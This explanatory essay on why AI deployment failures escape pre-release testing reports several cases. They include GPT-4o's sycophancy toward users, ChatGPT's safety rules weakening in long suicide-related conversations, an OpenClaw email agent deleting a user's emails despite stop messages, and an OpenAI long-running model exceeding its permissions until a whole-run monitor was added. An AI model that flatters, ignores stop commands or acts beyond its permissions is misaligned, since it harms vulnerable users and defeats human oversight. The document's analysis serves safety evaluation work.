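On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Scores on OpenAI's fixed test sets generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. None of the tests required for release specifically measured sycophancy.

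OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. The company changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test missed the sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the replies, and people often like flattery. A larger A/B test would have measured their approval more precisely and still missed the problem. Drift was not the main problem, because the model changed within two days, too quickly for a shift in users' messages to explain the new behavior. The test also used current production inputs, so a newer test set would not have helped by itself. A fixed set of messages that invite flattery, graded for sycophancy and run on both versions of the model, might well have caught the problem.

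OpenAI initially attributed the sycophancy to the combined effect of several training changes. One change rewarded replies that users had given a thumbs-up, and together the changes may have weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The company did not report retraining the model with each change removed in turn, so this cause is inferred.

Drift may help explain why nobody was measuring sycophancy before release. OpenAI had noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, but this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a partner than to someone polishing a poem, so the change in use made the same fault more serious. A short trial may also miss harm that builds up slowly. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's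 first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over bad behavior even when users' reactions look good.

### ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had assisted in his death (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*). In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but break its safety rules after many more messages.

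OpenAI said this happened because parts of the model's safety training weaken as a conversation grows. The statement referred to recent cases of people in crisis without naming them, and gave no failure rates or details of earlier tests. At that point, the company's statement was the only public evidence that conversation length was the cause.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), describes a new set of long conversations based on real situations and selected because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in longer conversations. On requests for self-harm instructions, the new version of GPT-5 was safer than the earlier one, and its safety held up better as conversations went on. This supports the August statement, although replays of other real conversations have shown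 how hard it is to separate the effect of length from that of content. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

The tests later became interactive. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced evaluations that simulate extended conversations. According to the company's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, the simulated user responds to the tested model's own replies so that the conversation can go in different directions.

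OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, describes changes to the product as well. A separate model now writes "safety summaries", short notes about serious warning signs in earlier conversations. ChatGPT can use them for a limited time if a related risk comes up in a new chat. Together with new training, the changes increased safe responses on OpenAI's internal tests:

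| Type of risk | Improvement within one long conversation | Improvement across several conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after. If the 50% is a relative gain, the share of safe responses could have risen from 20% to 30%, leaving 70% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe. The figures also can't show whether safety now drops less over a long conversation, because a model that improved equally at every length would also score higher on long conversations. Showing this would require separate results for short and long versions of the same situations.

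The summaries could introduce errors of their own. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences with and without the summaries.

### A bug in resumed coding sessions

The clearest evidence of a cause comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change from March 26, 2026, meant to make old sessions cheaper and faster to resume. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug made it do so on every later turn as well. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive.

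The change had passed code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions resumed after being idle for over an hour. Another change, to the way Claude Code displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the versions built for customers. After users complained, the engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, and they fixed the bug on April 10.

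The cause is established in this case, because the engineers found the faulty code and it explains the symptoms. A software update changed what the model received in resumed sessions, and the tests didn't reveal it. Customers had presumably taken breaks before March too, so their behavior may not have drifted.

An ordinary test could have detected another fault from the same period, but Anthropic had not run the right one before release. On April 16, after weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality, it added an instruction that limited most final replies to 100 words. When engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop, and they removed the instruction on April 20. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions.

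### An email agent and a larger inbox

The email assistant described earlier, which lost an instruction when its history was summarized, closely resembles a case from February 2026. Willison (2026) reproduces posts by Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, about OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Yue had asked it to suggest emails to delete and to take no action until told. This had worked well on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent started deleting emails and continued despite messages telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

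Yue said that the larger inbox had triggered compaction and that the summary had dropped the instruction. If so, more trials on the small inbox would not have revealed the problem, because none would have been long enough to trigger compaction.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says she deleted instructions that told the agent to be proactive and may have missed one. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* states that the outlet could not independently verify what happened to the inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also lists the case, but relies on a news story about Yue's own account. Confirming the cause would require reading the summary and running the task again with the missing instruction restored.

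None of these accounts describes a confirmed fix. Other users suggested keeping such instructions in a separate file, where compaction can't remove them.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model exceeded its permissions in ways that existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

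Long tasks give a model more chances to do something it shouldn't. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking an unauthorized action at each step, independently of the other steps. It would take at least one such action in about 0.5% of 50-step tasks and about 39% of 5,000-step tasks, so a test made of short tasks could easily miss such behavior.

But the model had changed as well as the tasks. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a restriction, so longer tests might not have revealed the same failures in them. OpenAI didn't publish results for the new model on short and long versions of the same task, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from length. The company did find that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which suggests that length contributed. Training a model to remember instructions kept its behavior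 aligned for longer.

OpenAI also changed its supervision of the model so that a monitor follows the whole run instead of judging each action alone, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

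### What a case can show

A well-documented failure shows that a set of tests has a gap, and it can also reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought to test, such as the repeated deletion of a model's reasoning. The evidence for that mechanism is stronger if someone can reproduce the failure and make it stop. Anthropic traced its bug to faulty code, but Microsoft's explanation of Bing Chat's behavior remained an opinion because the company had not publicly shown that it could reproduce the behavior and stop it.

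A case can't show how common a failure is, because it doesn't include the conversations that went well. Even a company with access to its own logs has trouble estimating this. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Its updated GPT-5 gave compliant replies in 91% of a set of difficult conversations on this subject. With the 2.6 billion daily messages that Chatterji and colleagues reported for June 2025, it is tempting to multiply:

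2.6 billion × 0.05% × 9% = 117,000 bad replies a day

This calculation is wrong, because OpenAI picked the difficult conversations to make models fail. It warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

The 0.05% figure is also uncertain, because false alarms can greatly inflate an estimate of something so rare. If the true rate were 0.05%, a classifier that found every real case but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other messages would produce an estimate of about 0.15%.

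Public cases are also an unrepresentative sample of failures. Yue's lost emails made the news partly because of Yue's job, and a stranger's probably would not have. Companies choose which of their failures to describe in detail. When a test catches a fault before release, there is usually no incident to report, so a list of incidents can't show how often testing works.

### Turning an incident into a test

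Developers can turn an incident into a new test. They save the history up to the failure, remove personal details, and write down what the system should have done. For an agent, they also have to restore the files and permissions it had at the time. They can vary the wording, the length and the task so that a model can't pass just by learning the original case.

OpenAI built tests from its long-running model's failures and reports that improving the model's scores on those tests also made it safer in real use. This is encouraging, because better test scores don't always lead to better behavior in real use, but the company gives no figures.

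A small set of incidents can make a fix look better than it is. If the old model repeats each failure in only 20% of reruns and developers replay ten incidents once each, the unchanged model has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing them all. Developers therefore need to run the old model too, and to run each case many times. OpenAI notes that its replays could not guarantee the same misbehavior, because the model's output varies and the environment was an imperfect copy.

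Tests based on incidents also become fixed test sets, and they can't cover a failure that hasn't happened yet. Like other sets built from failures, they can't be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

### Staged release and monitoring

Because no test set covers everything, OpenAI argues for combining tests with a limited release, close monitoring and the ability to withdraw the model. Consider a hypothetical product with a million sessions a day. A new version causes a serious failure in one session in 10,000, the developers notice after five reports, and going back to the old version takes a day. If users report every failure, the results are roughly:

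| Who gets the new version | Time until the fifth report | Failures before the old version is back |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of sessions | 5 days | 6 |
| All sessions | about 1 hour | 105 |

The benefit of a limited release depends heavily on monitoring. If users report only one failure in ten, five reports require 50 failures, which take 50 days to occur in the limited release. The full release then causes about 150 failures and the limited release about 51, a ratio of about 3 to 1 instead of more than 17 to 1.

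A small release can also fail to reveal a fault that affects few requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes software faults that made some of Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. The company normally tries changes on small groups first, yet its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Drift in users' inputs has a different cause, but it is similarly hard to distinguish from normal variation through monitoring.

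Suppose 5% of replies normally fail, and a fault adds 50 percentage points to the failure rate of the requests it affects. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.4 points. Developers would need to grade about 24,000 replies from each version to have an even chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level. If the fault affects 16% of requests, about 100 replies from each would be enough. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, which can catch a fault that grows after release.

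A trial can also miss failures because of who takes part or how long it lasts. Employees may use different software from customers, as some of Anthropic's did. The company now wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code. A two-day trial can't reveal harm that takes weeks of conversations to develop.

The main drawback of staged release is that some users encounter failures first. During Claude Code's problems, according to Fortune (2026), several heavy users said they had canceled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic could partly compensate subscribers by resetting their usage limits, but no company can undo the harm if a chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone who is suicidal. For such failures, developers should first test with replays and simulated users, even though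 these are less realistic. They can also ask for volunteers, as OpenAI proposed after the GPT-4o update, though volunteers may not be the people most at risk.

Early warnings help only if someone acts on them. Digital Trends reports that a user complained about Bing Chat's behavior on November 23, 2022, apparently during an earlier trial, more than two months before the public preview. OpenAI's own expert testers warned the company about the GPT-4o update, but it released the update anyway.
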